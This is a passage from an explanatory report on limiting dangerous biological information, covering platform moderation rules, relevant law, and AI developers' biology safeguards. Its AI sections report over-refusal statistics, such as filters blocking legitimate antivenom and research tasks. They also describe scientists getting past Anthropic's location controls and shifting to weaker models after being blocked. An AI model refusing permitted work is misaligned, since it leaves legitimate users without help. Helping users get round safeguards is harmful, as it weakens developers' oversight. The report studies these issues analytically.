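| Meta | Weapons instructions with "language explicitly stating the goal to seriously injure or kill people", or with images of the result | Non-violent purposes, such as martial arts and military training |
| YouTube | Instructions for activities "meant to kill or severely harm others" | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic context; public interest |
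| TikTok | "Instructions on how to commit crimes that may harm people, animals, or property" | Documentary or educational content, fiction, criticism |
| Reddit | Illegal content, and users or communities that "incite violence" | None in the sitewide rules |
| Discord | Instructions for putting together "dangerous and/or regulated goods" | None in the explainer |

TikTok was due to replace these guidelines on 24 September 2026, according to *Community Guidelines* (2026), a page that tracks changes to them.

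None of the rules in the table mentions biology, and they would treat the same biological post differently. Suppose someone posts a complete method for growing the fictional Velm virus and gives no reason. The post would probably not break Meta's rule on weapons, which depends on a stated goal or violent images. Meta is stricter about explosives and removes instructions for making or using them unless the context shows a non-violent purpose. YouTube's rule does not require a stated goal, but it might not cover the post either, because growing a virus is a routine laboratory task and not obviously "meant to kill". TikTok's rule covers harm to animals, so it would apply to instructions for infecting a herd, but perhaps not to those for growing the virus.

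Discord's rule might cover the post, because the company counts anything that could reasonably help cause physical harm as a dangerous good. But read literally, the rule would also forbid a lot of ordinary microbiology.

Removing instructions only when the poster states a goal of harming people makes sense for guns, because hunters and sport shooters exchange instructions all the time. It works badly for biology, because the people most worth stopping have every reason to hide their plans, and a well-meaning expert can reveal just as much dangerous detail.

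The exceptions for education and science raise the opposite problem, since a sincere lecture can contain the same dangerous detail as a malicious post. YouTube offers a good solution in one of its examples, a documentary that would be allowed because it shows drug use in a community, discourages it, and does not explain how to make or buy the drugs. A film about biological weapons could likewise show what they did to people and leave out how they were made.

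Meta can also keep a newsworthy post that breaks its rules. According to its *Community Standards*, it first weighs the public interest against the risk of harm. Meta rarely makes this exception. According to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025*, it did so 44 times in a year, including 20 times for politicians, so a scientist or local reporter has to rely on the exceptions within each rule.

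Those exceptions can be hard to interpret. The Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's decisions, disagreed with Meta's claim that "recreational self-defense" had "a plain meaning" in the weapons rule. The Board also wanted the rule to say that Meta does not consider self-defence during armed conflicts. Meta's current text refers to "educational self-defence" and gives examples, but still does not mention armed conflict.

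### Wikipedia and Stack Exchange

Wikipedia limits dangerous detail partly through rules unrelated to security. Its articles should not read like instruction manuals, which excludes most laboratory protocols. Editors must support what they write with published sources, so the site should not be the first to publish a discovery. They may not combine sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states, which discourages anyone from piecing together a new method from scattered papers.

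These rules leave some gaps. An encyclopedia collects scattered facts, so a well-sourced article could still draw attention to an obscure weakness. Wikipedia also has a policy against censorship, so an editor who wants to remove a passage usually does better to argue that it is too detailed or poorly sourced than that it is dangerous. Even after an editor deletes a sentence, it stays in the article's public history unless an administrator hides the old version.

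Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, relies on rules about question quality. Users can close a question that is vague or too broad, and the biology site rejects homework questions from people who have not attempted an answer. Someone who lazily asks for a complete method will therefore often get no answer. But the same rules favor a precise question about why one step keeps failing, and answering it could give the most help to someone planning misuse, so a question's quality is no evidence that answering it is safe.

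### Five tests and four posts

A moderator can apply five tests to a post. They do not depend on the company's definition of a weapon.

- **Specificity:** Could someone act on the details, or does the post only describe a danger in general terms?
- **Completeness:** How much of the work would a reader still have to figure out?
- **Stated intent:** Does the author say they want to hurt someone, or praise people who have?
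- **Audience:** Who is likely to see the post, and what have they come for?
- **Gathering:** Does the post turn scattered public facts into something a reader could use?

The table applies them to four invented posts about Velm.

| Post | What the tests find | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A newspaper reports that Velm has spread to 40 farms because a batch of vaccine failed | Large audience, but nothing a reader could use to cause an outbreak | Leave it up |
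| A student asks why the vaccine protects some cattle and not others, and mentions an exam on Friday | General question with an ordinary purpose | Leave it up and check the answers if the discussion becomes more specific |
| A user links to a published paper on how Velm spreads and writes "Worth reading" | The paper may be specific, but the post adds almost nothing to it | Leave it up |
| A user asks for full instructions for growing Velm and says a neighbour's herd "has it coming" | No technical information, but a stated wish to do harm | Hide it, block replies, keep a copy and consider telling the police |

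The request for instructions would score zero for specificity and completeness, yet it is the only one of the four that needs urgent action, so a moderator should not add up the results. Blocking replies matters as much as hiding the request, because the danger lies in what someone might reply. If the user had not mentioned the neighbour, the moderator could simply close the discussion, because the user might be a veterinary student who does not know where to ask.

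Small changes would also alter the other decisions. Suppose the user who shared the paper had instead linked to six papers, explained which part to take from each, and put the parts in order. Every fact would still be public, but the post would save a reader months of searching, so a biologist should review it before the moderator lets it stay up. If the newspaper had printed the exact reason the vaccine failed, the moderator would have to decide whether farmers needed that detail or only the number of the faulty batch.

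Moderators should read very little into it when a user doesn't state their intent, because people rarely announce that they plan to commit a crime, and harmless users have no reason to explain their purpose.

### From report to appeal

Suppose a user reports a TikTok post that explains how to overcome a difficult step in growing Velm. TikTok's software would have checked the post before it appeared. The company says the software checks keywords, images, audio and similarity to earlier violations, then removes the post or, if the case is doubtful, sends it to a person. In 2024, more than 96% of the content the software removed came down before anyone had viewed it.

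Automatic removal works best for clear violations such as nudity. Dangerous biological content is less clear-cut and extremely rare, so even very accurate software would produce mostly false alarms. For example, a platform might receive 100 million posts a day, ten of which contain dangerous biological instructions. If its software caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged one in every 100,000 harmless posts, moderators would receive 1,009 posts a day, of which 1,000 would be harmless. At ten minutes per post, reviewing them would take about 21 people working eight-hour days.

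Some platforms may depend more on users' reports. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* describes how Meta stopped searching for violations of all but its most serious policies, such as those on child exploitation and terrorist content. Those policies might not cover a post about biology that has no visible link to terrorism.

An ordinary moderator can recognise a threat against a neighbour but probably cannot tell whether a laboratory tip is new, correct or important. The moderator should hide the post and ask a biologist. A few hours' delay does little harm in most cases, but if the post stays up, nobody can recall the copies readers make. Delay may do more harm during an outbreak, when farmers may need accurate advice that day.

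TikTok gives its misinformation moderators special training and access to outside fact-checkers. It also lets hundreds of safety organisations report content through a separate channel. A platform could make similar arrangements with a few biologists. The biologists should view suspect posts inside a restricted system and record whether each post breaks the rule, but not why the method would work.

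If the biologist confirms the danger, the moderator can remove the post or limit its reach. Removal is better if the post includes a technical detail that works. Limiting its reach may be enough when the facts are well known and the concern is that millions of people will notice them. TikTok can exclude a video from its main recommendations and make it harder to find in search, and Reddit can restrict a whole community. Neither measure stops someone who already has the link from opening it.

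The platform should keep a copy of any removed post that may be evidence, along with the account details and the time of posting. The EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content normally requires companies to preserve such content for six months after removing it. American authorities can require a company to preserve records for 90 days and can renew the request for another 90. Only employees who need the copy should be able to open it.

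Companies use different standards for going to the police. TikTok reports a "specific, credible, and imminent threat" of death or serious injury. Meta cooperates with the police when it sees a "genuine risk of physical harm or direct threats to public safety". Meta's standard suits biology better, because someone trying to make a weapon may need months or years, so the threat would not be imminent. The EU's Digital Services Act is also broad. It requires hosting companies to tell the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, including one that is likely but has not yet happened.

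The platform should then tell the author which rule the post broke and how to appeal, without repeating the dangerous passage. The European Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026), a public record of one TikTok removal, names the rule on harassment and explains it in general terms. Meta normally allows appeals too, but makes an exception for "extreme safety concerns". Biological posts might fall under this exception, even though a moderator without scientific training is especially likely to misjudge them. A second biologist could hear such appeals in private.

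### What the law covers

Companies can remove far more than the law forbids. In the United States, the First Amendment limits only the government's power to restrict speech, so it doesn't stop a company from deciding what to host. Criminal law still determines when the author or a reader has committed an offence and when a company must act.

Section 58 of the UK's *Terrorism Act 2000* is unusually broad. It applies to anyone who collects, records or possesses information "of a kind likely to be useful" to a terrorist, or who views it online. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the person planned an attack. British courts have narrowed the offence to information that would give a terrorist practical help, which excludes propaganda alone and ordinary railway timetables.

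Section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000*, which is aimed at people who gather information, provides a defence for those who prove they had "a reasonable excuse". A 2019 amendment made clear that this includes journalism, academic research, and cases where the person had no reason to know what the document contained. The list is not exhaustive, so a moderator who opens a reported document or keeps it as evidence should also have a good defence. Other laws cover the distribution of terrorist publications and the duties of online platforms.

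American law depends much more on intent. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* traces the federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), to the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. Within hours, someone had posted the recipe for a similar bomb on the internet. The US Department of Justice told Congress in 1997 that anyone could easily find detailed instructions for bombs and even weapons of mass destruction, and that there was circumstantial evidence that defendants in several cases had used such material. Instructions for a bomb are much easier to follow than instructions for a biological weapon, so this evidence is of little use in judging how much the latter would help a reader.

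The statute, which Congress passed in 1999, creates two offences. As the Congressional Research Service quotes it, the first is to teach or distribute information about making or using an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, including a biological weapon, "with the intent" that someone use the information for a federal crime of violence. The second is to give such information to a particular person knowing that they intend to use it for such a crime.

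The intent requirement reflects how strongly the First Amendment protects speech. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the government may not punish people for advocating lawbreaking unless they mean to incite imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. Teaching a method is different from advocating a crime, but a ban on all dangerous instruction would also cover textbooks. In 1997 a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. For the purposes of that ruling, the publisher had conceded that it intended criminals to use the book, an admission few publishers would make.

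The statute would therefore apply to someone who knowingly helped a reader plan a violent federal crime with a biological weapon, but not to a scientist who posted the same information to impress colleagues or a blogger who wanted to warn the public.

The EU's 2021 regulation applies to companies, and its definition of terrorist content includes instructions for making or using weapons or "noxious or hazardous substances" for the purpose of a terrorist offence. Under EU law, developing biological weapons with a terrorist aim is one of those offences. A company has one hour to comply with a national authority's order to remove such content. If it persistently ignores orders, it can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

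The regulation exempts material published for education, journalism, art or research, or to counter terrorism, though the authorities may examine whether that is its true purpose. It does not cover private messages or require companies to monitor everything their users post.

Neither the American statute nor the EU regulation covers well-meaning people who reveal too much. Section 58 could in principle apply to them, but many would have a reasonable excuse. Since researchers may come up with more dangerous ideas than terrorists do, the law leaves a large part of the problem to the platforms' own rules.

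### What companies count

None of the companies' published figures on enforcement that follow separates biological content.

| Company and period | Relevant figures | Where a biological post might appear |
|---|---|---|
| Snap, second half of 2025 | 324,887 enforcement actions for weapons and 22,264 for terrorism and violent extremism | Either category |
| TikTok, first quarter of 2026 | About 184 million videos removed, 12.6% of them for breaking rules on safety and civility | Safety and civility, or regulated goods |
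| Facebook, EU report of August 2025 | 1,965 orders from national authorities, 92 of them about violence and incitement | Violence and incitement, or the 483 orders under "other" |

The Snap figures come from the company that runs Snapchat. The TikTok figures appear in the Associated Press of Pakistan's *TikTok removes 184 mln videos globally, 22.5 mln in Pakistan*, and the Facebook figures in a report by Meta (2025).

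Snap's report also gives a median time of three minutes from detecting a weapons violation to taking final action. That may be long enough to recognise a gun for sale, but it is too short for a biologist to check whether a laboratory tip is new.

Without separate figures for biological posts, outsiders cannot tell whether platforms see ten dangerous ones a year or ten thousand, or how many harmless ones they remove by mistake. A company could report each year, without helping an attacker, how many posts a biologist reviewed, how many the company removed, and how many it restored. California tried to make companies report on categories of content, but TikTok left those details out of its report because federal courts had found the requirements unconstitutional.

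### Mistakes, copies and the Streisand effect

Companies remove many posts by mistake. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* puts "enforcement precision" at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram for the first half of 2026, which implies that roughly one action in 11 or 12 was wrong. The error rate for posts about biology could be much higher, since the subject is technical and dangerous posts are rare.

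The encyclopedia article *YouTube moderation* describes an October 2025 dispute over YouTube's removal of ordinary computer tutorials as "dangerous" or "harmful". The creators complained that YouTube rejected their appeals within about a minute, apparently without human review. YouTube denied that automation was responsible. A similar mistake with a veterinarian's video about Velm could leave farmers unable to recognise a sick cow, and the veterinarian might not post again.

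Removal also does less good when copies exist elsewhere. Wikipedia and Stack Exchange let people download their content in bulk, so a passage that a moderator deletes may survive in thousands of files. Platforms can stop users from uploading a removed file again by checking the hash, or digital fingerprint, of each upload against a list of hashes of removed files. Companies already share such lists to block images of child abuse, and a hash does not reveal what the file contains. The method fails if someone rewrites the text, which an AI model can do in seconds. Taking down one copy can still help if it is the one most people would find.

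A conspicuous removal can draw more attention to the information it was meant to suppress. This is called the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, who sued in 2003 over an aerial photograph of her house in a public collection of pictures of the California coast. People had downloaded the photograph six times before the lawsuit, including twice on behalf of her lawyers. More than 420,000 people visited the website in the following month.

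A French intelligence agency made the same mistake with information it considered a security risk. In April 2013 it pressed a volunteer Wikipedia administrator in France to delete an article about a military radio station. An editor in Switzerland restored the article, and it briefly became the most viewed page on the French Wikipedia. Much of its content had come from a television report that the air force had helped make.

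Such stories exaggerate the risk because removals that work attract little attention. TikTok takes down millions of videos every month, and hardly any become famous as a result. The effect seems most likely when the material already has an audience, when the person or body demanding removal is powerful, and when the demand looks unreasonable.

In a borderline case, moderators can roughly estimate whether removing a post would reduce the number of people who read it. News stories about removals usually report that a post existed without reprinting the instructions, so their readers mostly learn where to look. Suppose a post would attract another 300 readers if it stayed up, and a story about its removal would attract 100,000, of whom one in a hundred would go on to find a copy. The story would then lead 1,000 people to the instructions, so removal would reduce the expected number of readers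 only if the chance of a story were below 30%. If the story did reprint the instructions, all 100,000 would see them, and the threshold would be 0.3%.

The safest time to remove a post is before anyone has noticed it. If it has already spread widely, the moderator can ask the author to edit out the dangerous detail, or can stop recommending the post without announcing it publicly. The company should still tell the author what it has done, because a secret restriction could attract the news coverage the company was trying to avoid if someone discovers it later.

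## Setting limits on what AI systems explain

A moderator can hide a dangerous post before most users see it, but an AI model's answer reaches the person who asked within seconds. The model also writes a new answer each time, so its developer cannot approve the text in advance and can only set rules for classes of questions.

### How an answer differs from a published text

A published method is the same for every reader, so it can't correct a beginner who misunderstands a step. A language model can help because the beginner can describe what went wrong, ask what to do next, and get advice suited to their equipment and training. The model can also put some tacit knowledge into words, although trials have given mixed results on how much this helps novices.

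A conversation is also harder to judge than a paper because the danger may depend on where the questions are leading. A developer that checks messages one at a time may miss a worrying pattern, or block a veterinary student whose question sounds alarming only out of context.

In other ways a developer has more control than an editor. A developer that finds its model reveals too much can change the rules the same day, and nobody who asks later will get the old answer. The model can also answer only part of a question. If a farmer asks why the Velm vaccine failed, it can explain how to recognise and report sick cattle without revealing which changes in the virus make the vaccine ineffective.

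Developers limit what AI systems explain by training the model to decline certain requests and by running separate filters that check what users ask and what the model writes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses smaller AI systems called classifiers as filters.

### Three sets of biology

Banning all questions about dangerous microbes would shut out doctors and vaccine researchers as well as attackers. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a test from SecureBio, instead divides biology into three sets.

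| Set | What it covers | Example about Velm | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | A tiny number of the most dangerous topics, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens | How to get a live sample without a permit | Nobody, except specially vetted safety testers |
| Biomedical dual-use research | Detailed laboratory methods with both legitimate uses and notable potential for misuse | How to measure the amount of live virus in a culture | Researchers the developer has verified |
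| Related biology | Ordinary biology, and general or well-known facts about risky subjects | How a vaccine protects cattle | Everyone |

Ten of the 24 themes in the related biology set, including biosafety and biological weapons, are close to the boundary. Questions on these themes show whether a model is reacting to dangerous detail or to a frightening subject. Refusing to say when countries banned biological weapons, for example, would be a reaction to the subject and would protect nobody.

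The middle set is the hardest to handle because a developer that cannot tell a virologist from an attacker must either refuse both or answer both.

### Scores on dangerous and harmless questions

Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote BioTIER's 542 questions: 249 on catastrophe avoidance, 149 on biomedical dual-use research and 144 on related biology. Marshall and colleagues asked 52 models from ten developers each question ten times. They counted refusals as correct on the catastrophe avoidance and dual-use questions because they were testing what an unverified member of the public could learn.

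The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the 398 dangerous questions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most, but it answered only 76.3% of the 144 harmless ones, fewer than any other model. Among the strictest models, over-refusal (declining a legitimate, harmless request because it resembles a dangerous one) was concentrated in the themes close to the boundary. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, in many cases probably because they refused few questions of any kind.

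Stricter safeguards need not make a model less useful. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the dangerous questions in May and 73.5% on 2 July, while its score on the harmless ones hardly changed. Published scores can also be badly out of date within weeks. Between the same two tests, the refusal rate fell from 67.2% to 52.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and from 80.2% to 68.0% for xAI's Grok 4.20.

One developer's caution also achieves little if other developers' models answer the same questions. The most permissive model answered about 95% of the dangerous questions, and there were only ten that every model usually refused. Most models answered every question on one dangerous theme, which Marshall and colleagues identify only by a code.

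A high refusal rate is imperfect evidence of safety. The graders recorded whether a model supplied what the user had asked for, not whether the answer was correct or usable. Each question was also a single message, so the test left out follow-up questions, the feature that most distinguishes a chatbot from a textbook.

In BioSecBench-Refusal, Wintermute and colleagues gave longer tasks to AI agents that could open files and run analyses. Across 16 combinations of model and software, the agents refused between 7% and 74% of the 61 legitimate tasks and 1% to 62% of the 46 tasks that concealed a hazard. Nearly every combination refused legitimate tasks more often than dangerous ones.

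Most refusals came from the developers' filters, which stopped the task before the model analysed it. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%. One legitimate task, similar to antivenom research, required molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, and the word "toxin" alone could trigger a filter. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters react to wording more than to the underlying biology.

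They expect models to do better by reasoning about the biology, but the evidence is still limited. When they asked GPT-5.5 and Grok to judge the dangerous tasks instead of carrying them out, the models correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of them, compared with 13% before. The filters had also blocked so many requests that few cases were left to compare.

Refusing a legitimate task isn't always a mistake. Wintermute and colleagues adapted these tasks from published research and do not claim that the tasks are perfectly safe. A developer that refuses them is stricter than the journals that published the research. That may be reasonable, because a journal does not help its readers carry out the method.

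False alarms do more damage when an agent works through many steps, because one refusal can end the whole task. If a filter has a 2% chance of wrongly stopping each step, and the steps are independent, a 20-step task has about a 33% chance of being wrongly stopped.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow

Since 9 November 2026, Anthropic has offered its most capable model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both are the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong biology safeguards and is available to all users, while organisations doing beneficial work in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos 5.2. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) states that Mythos does not have those safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the previous version more precisely, stating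 that approved life scientists get safeguards designed for professional research and that all other safeguards stay in place.

The most detailed account of the public rules is Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), from August. It sorts requests into four groups.

| Request | What happens |
|---|---|
| Clearly harmless, such as understanding symptoms or learning biology | Fable answers |
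| Very likely harmless, but close to the boundary | The filter blocks Fable as a safety margin |
| Dual-use, including virology, toxicology and molecular design | The filter blocks Fable |
| Clearly harmful | The filter blocks Fable |

When the filter blocks Fable, the system passes the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. A virologist may still get an answer, though a weaker one. This is less frustrating than a refusal, but safety then also depends on the second model's limits.

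Anthropic bases these rules on its own risk assessment. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. That is a reason to keep the details of known weapons from the general public. The company also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. That uncertainty helps explain why the filter also covers advanced research that no novice could carry out.

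OpenAI also sets different limits for the public and approved users. In its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI says it takes a conservative, safety-first approach in dual-use cases. Selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company can get a less restricted version after OpenAI considers their governance and safety, including their biosafety and security controls.

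### Researchers' complaints and the replies

pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers in June, when they learned that Anthropic's Fable 5 would send some questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to an older model. Anthropic had promoted Fable 5 partly as a tool for drug discovery.

In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic conceded that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, but said they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Biologists could be interrupted much more often than that. If 3% of sessions concerned biology and the safeguards interrupted every one, the overall figure could still be below 5%.

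Anthropic later explained that it had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because misuse in biology could be catastrophic and waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. This is a fair defence, since biologists could still use the older model and were no worse off than before, though they did fall behind colleagues in other fields.

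In August the company rewrote the filter's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. In the company's own tests, the system switched to the weaker model about 85% less often on biology questions. The change mainly helped people with medical or elementary questions, and a professional virologist may have noticed little difference. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development, and said it was committed to changing that through trusted access.

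OpenAI likewise admits that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. Both companies rely on checking the user, and neither claims that a better filter will solve the whole problem.

### From what is asked to who asks

Suppose 10,000 biologists and ten malicious people want the same detailed advice on growing Velm. A filter based only on the question has to allow all of their requests or none. If an identity check approves 90% of the biologists and 5% of the malicious people, the advice reaches 9,000 biologists and, on average, 0.5 malicious people.

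Those invented rates hold only if malicious people stand out, but a careful attacker might have a doctorate and a university post. Approved users also get a more capable service, so wrongly approving someone can do more harm than a mistake by the public filter. Developers therefore need to keep monitoring approved users and limit each one to the kind of help their work requires.

When a company checks users, it also partly judges credentials instead of biology. Confirming a user's employer is easier than deciding whether an experiment is dangerous, but relying on credentials favours large institutions. OpenAI's programme requires an existing service agreement. According to Anthropic, its Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, at first offered Mythos only to a set of American organisations. The company planned to admit others in the US and abroad, and it had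 expanded the programme by November.

A student or an independent scientist in a poor country may be as honest as a professor at a famous university but find it much harder to prove their honesty. Exemptions for particular projects can help a little. Anthropic told applicants to its rare disease grants, who included small nonprofits, that projects likely to trigger the biology filters might be eligible for an exemption.

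### Five cases from Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. The cases come from a review of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic believes no company had previously published such evidence about its own service. The scientists had evaded Anthropic's controls on which countries can use Claude, and none of them used Fable or Mythos.

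| Work | Legitimate purpose | Reason for concern | What the filters did |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grant application to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Better vaccines and treatments | It sought to change how the virus spreads and escapes immunity, at a military institute | Blocked the requests |
| Planning research on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Earlier warning of natural pandemic strains | The work could create such a strain, or cause an accident | Blocked high-risk work on stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones |
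| A grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox | Learning how to weaken a virus | The same knowledge could help someone strengthen one | Allowed it |
| A collection of venom molecules and software to improve them | New painkillers and antidepressants | Some of the molecules could incapacitate people | Largely allowed it |
| Redesigning toxins by computer | Mostly medical | The researcher wanted progress reports to keep the toxins' identities vague | Largely allowed it |

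The chikungunya request led to a wider investigation, in which Anthropic found an unauthorised service that gave dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, access to Claude. The company banned the associated accounts and shared its findings with governments and other AI developers, but the operator regained access within days. Claude later helped edit some of the project's research documents.

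In the bird flu case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical and much less useful than what its stronger models could have given. In the third case, Claude drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. This probably saved its user a lot of writing, but completing the experiment would still take much more work, and producing a weapon would take even more.

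Anthropic built the filters to stop novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The filters mostly allowed the last two projects because the researchers were studying new molecules that could become either medicines or poisons.

Anthropic could not determine what any of the scientists intended, and does not claim that they meant harm. It argues that an openly malicious request often comes from an unsophisticated user, because a skilled one can present the same work as medicine. The researchers themselves may not know the purpose of their work. Thousands of people worked for Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, and most of them believed their research was basic or defensive.

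The secrecy in these cases is also hard to interpret. A biologist in a country where Anthropic offers no service has to hide their location to use Claude for anything, including harmless work. Vague progress reports could conceal a weapons project or just protect an unpublished result. In the last two cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for breaking its location rules, a violation it could establish without knowing what the researchers wanted.

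Anthropic says the cases are evidence of significant dual-use research linked to states it is concerned about, "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude." In a separate search of 30 days of activity associated with such states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The New York Times headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* is more alarming than these findings support.

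The company concludes that only programmes for trusted users can safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities. The last three cases support the narrower point that a filter cannot reliably separate medicine from misuse. But credentials alone would not have settled any of the five cases, since all of them involved working scientists. A verification programme would also have had to judge the scientists' institutions and governments. The company sells access to its models, so it has a commercial interest in presenting such programmes as the answer.

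Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's interpretation because the company withheld the names of the institutions and countries, partly to protect the scientists. But independent experts could examine the evidence in confidence.

### Training data and downloadable models

Filters, identity checks and bans depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Developers who release a model for anyone to download cannot find out who is using a copy, add a better filter to it or take it back. The best downloadable model in the BioTIER test refused 47.1% of the dangerous questions, about half the rate of the strictest models.

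A developer can still limit what a downloadable model learns. Marshall and colleagues recommend leaving the catastrophe avoidance material out of the training data. The model would then reveal less, whoever owned the copy, and science would lose little because the material is a tiny part of biology. However, a model that can search the internet may find what its developer left out, and one that reasons well may work out some of it.

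Some developers also train their models on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic found that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous capabilities, including biological ones, even if few of the answers are about biology. The stronger model's safeguards do not carry over. Removing dangerous documents reduces the risk from a general-purpose model but therefore cannot eliminate it.

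Data limits may work better for specialised biological models, which learn from data such as genetic sequences and can help design new proteins and organisms. In 2026 *Science* published a proposal for controls on a small share of pathogen data. If a laboratory had measured how hundreds of changes to the Velm virus affect the vaccine, it could put those results under managed access and leave ordinary Velm genomes public. Developers could still train models to recognise the virus in sick cattle, but an unapproved developer would have much less data for training a model to defeat the vaccine.

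Such controls would be most useful for unreleased data, because people have already copied older collections and may have trained models on them. They would also delay vaccine makers and surveillance laboratories that had to apply for access during an outbreak. A public list of the controlled data could also be an attention hazard. A state with good laboratories could repeat the measurements, so the controls would mainly hinder groups that can train or adapt a model but cannot do the experiments.

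## Checking whether restraint does more harm than good

A vaccine maker who waits weeks for restricted data will probably complain, but many people harmed by secrecy never learn what they missed. A student may give up on a field that nobody would explain, or a laboratory may repeat a dangerous mistake that another laboratory kept quiet. Lewis and colleagues also say that inappropriate secrecy can hamper emergency response. A community that limits dangerous detail should therefore audit its rules from time to time.

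### Signs of excess

One warning sign is that newcomers cannot learn what problem they are meant to solve. An expert who told 80,000 Hours about struggling to define the problem also says that secrecy breeds resentment and some ridicule. This expert has met many early-career researchers who worried about misuse of their own work but did not know anyone was working on the problem.

*How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, a 2023 forum post by a researcher in the field, describes how some newcomers fall back on a few ideas that senior people consider safe, such as protective equipment. The author admits in the comments to starting work on protective equipment out of deference.

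Restraint may also leave estimates of the threat unchecked. According to the post, advanced respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost $40 billion. They last about five years, so maintaining the stockpile would cost roughly $8 billion a year. Anyone asked to fund this would want to know how likely the threat is, but the published estimates conflict. According to figures in the comments, superforecasters judged engineered pathogens about one-seventh as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction by 2100, while subject experts judged them nearly twice as likely as nuclear war to do so. The experts may have known something the forecasters did not, or they may have overestimated a danger they think about every day. Outsiders can't tell which without examining the reasons behind the estimates.

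People can sometimes argue for a policy without revealing sensitive information. Another commenter points out that natural pandemics and laboratory accidents can justify most policies, including stockpiles of basic protective equipment, without any mention of engineered weapons.

Secrecy is also excessive when it keeps information from people whose job is to stop an attack, such as staff at companies that screen DNA orders. Crawford and colleagues worry about a similar problem in outsourced laboratory work, where a customer could split a project into harmless-looking steps so that no worker sees what the steps produce together. An auditor could list everyone who has to recognise a danger and ask them what information they requested but did not get.

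Finally, a few insiders can gain authority that nobody can test. One expert told 80,000 Hours that a few people had used concerns about information hazards to gain a lot of power in biosecurity. The expert likes most of them but doesn't think they deserve that much trust, because they make too many mistakes on subjects where outsiders can check their reasoning. A community can test its insiders by asking them to forecast results it can check later. Active Site's laboratory trial provided such a test, and the experts' forecasts were too high.

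### What eleven experts told 80,000 Hours

Among the more cautious experts in the 80,000 Hours collection, one discloses information publicly only when that is absolutely necessary to reach the intended audience. Another thinks people underestimate malicious actors and must discuss the threats, but without recipes or very specific ideas. This expert recalls that in 2004 the National Academies favoured publishing all pathogen sequences, and thinks cheaper DNA synthesis has made that policy wrong for new pathogens that could cause a pandemic. A third is irritated by colleagues who find a frightening paper and then write another explaining exactly how to misuse it, but also complains that worries about information hazards have made important issues hard to discuss.

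The experts in the middle care most about who receives the information. One works in government and can pass a finding to people who can act on it, but thinks academics need a safe way to do the same. Two others also consider the audience, either varying the detail or asking whether the recipient can help. Another has no disciplined method and no good numbers on how likely malicious people are to try anything. This expert says that if few of them would try very hard, much of the concern about dual-use research is overblown.

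The remaining four lean towards openness. One says the field wrongly assumes a few people with similar backgrounds can solve the problem in private. Another argues that an adversary capable of exploiting new biotechnology can already understand the scientific literature, and wants ethicists and policy specialists to join the discussion. A third worries much less about dual-use information than about exciting stories, which they think inspire attackers.

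The expert who criticizes insiders' authority goes furthest, arguing that too much caution is now a much bigger problem than too little. This expert is usually unimpressed by the secrets colleagues share, but keeps them anyway to be cooperative and trustworthy.

The answers show the range of opinion, but not how common each view is. 80,000 Hours (2024) chose people it considered trustworthy and established, all of them at least in mid-career. This left out newcomers, who suffer much of the harm from secrecy, and probably also people who had left the field in frustration. The collection was published in September 2024, almost a year after the interviews. The 2025 laboratory trial or the misuse cases that Anthropic reported in 2026 could have changed some minds since then.

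### Other reasons for discretion

Gregory Lewis's reply to Crawford and colleagues suggests that an auditor could blame information hazards for silence that has other causes. He describes biosecurity as a mature field in which newcomers seldom have an idea that nobody has tried. He had three degrees and about five years in medicine and public health, but was still well below average in experience at most of the expert meetings he attended. A newcomer who finds little discussion on a forum may be missing conversations professionals have had elsewhere for decades.

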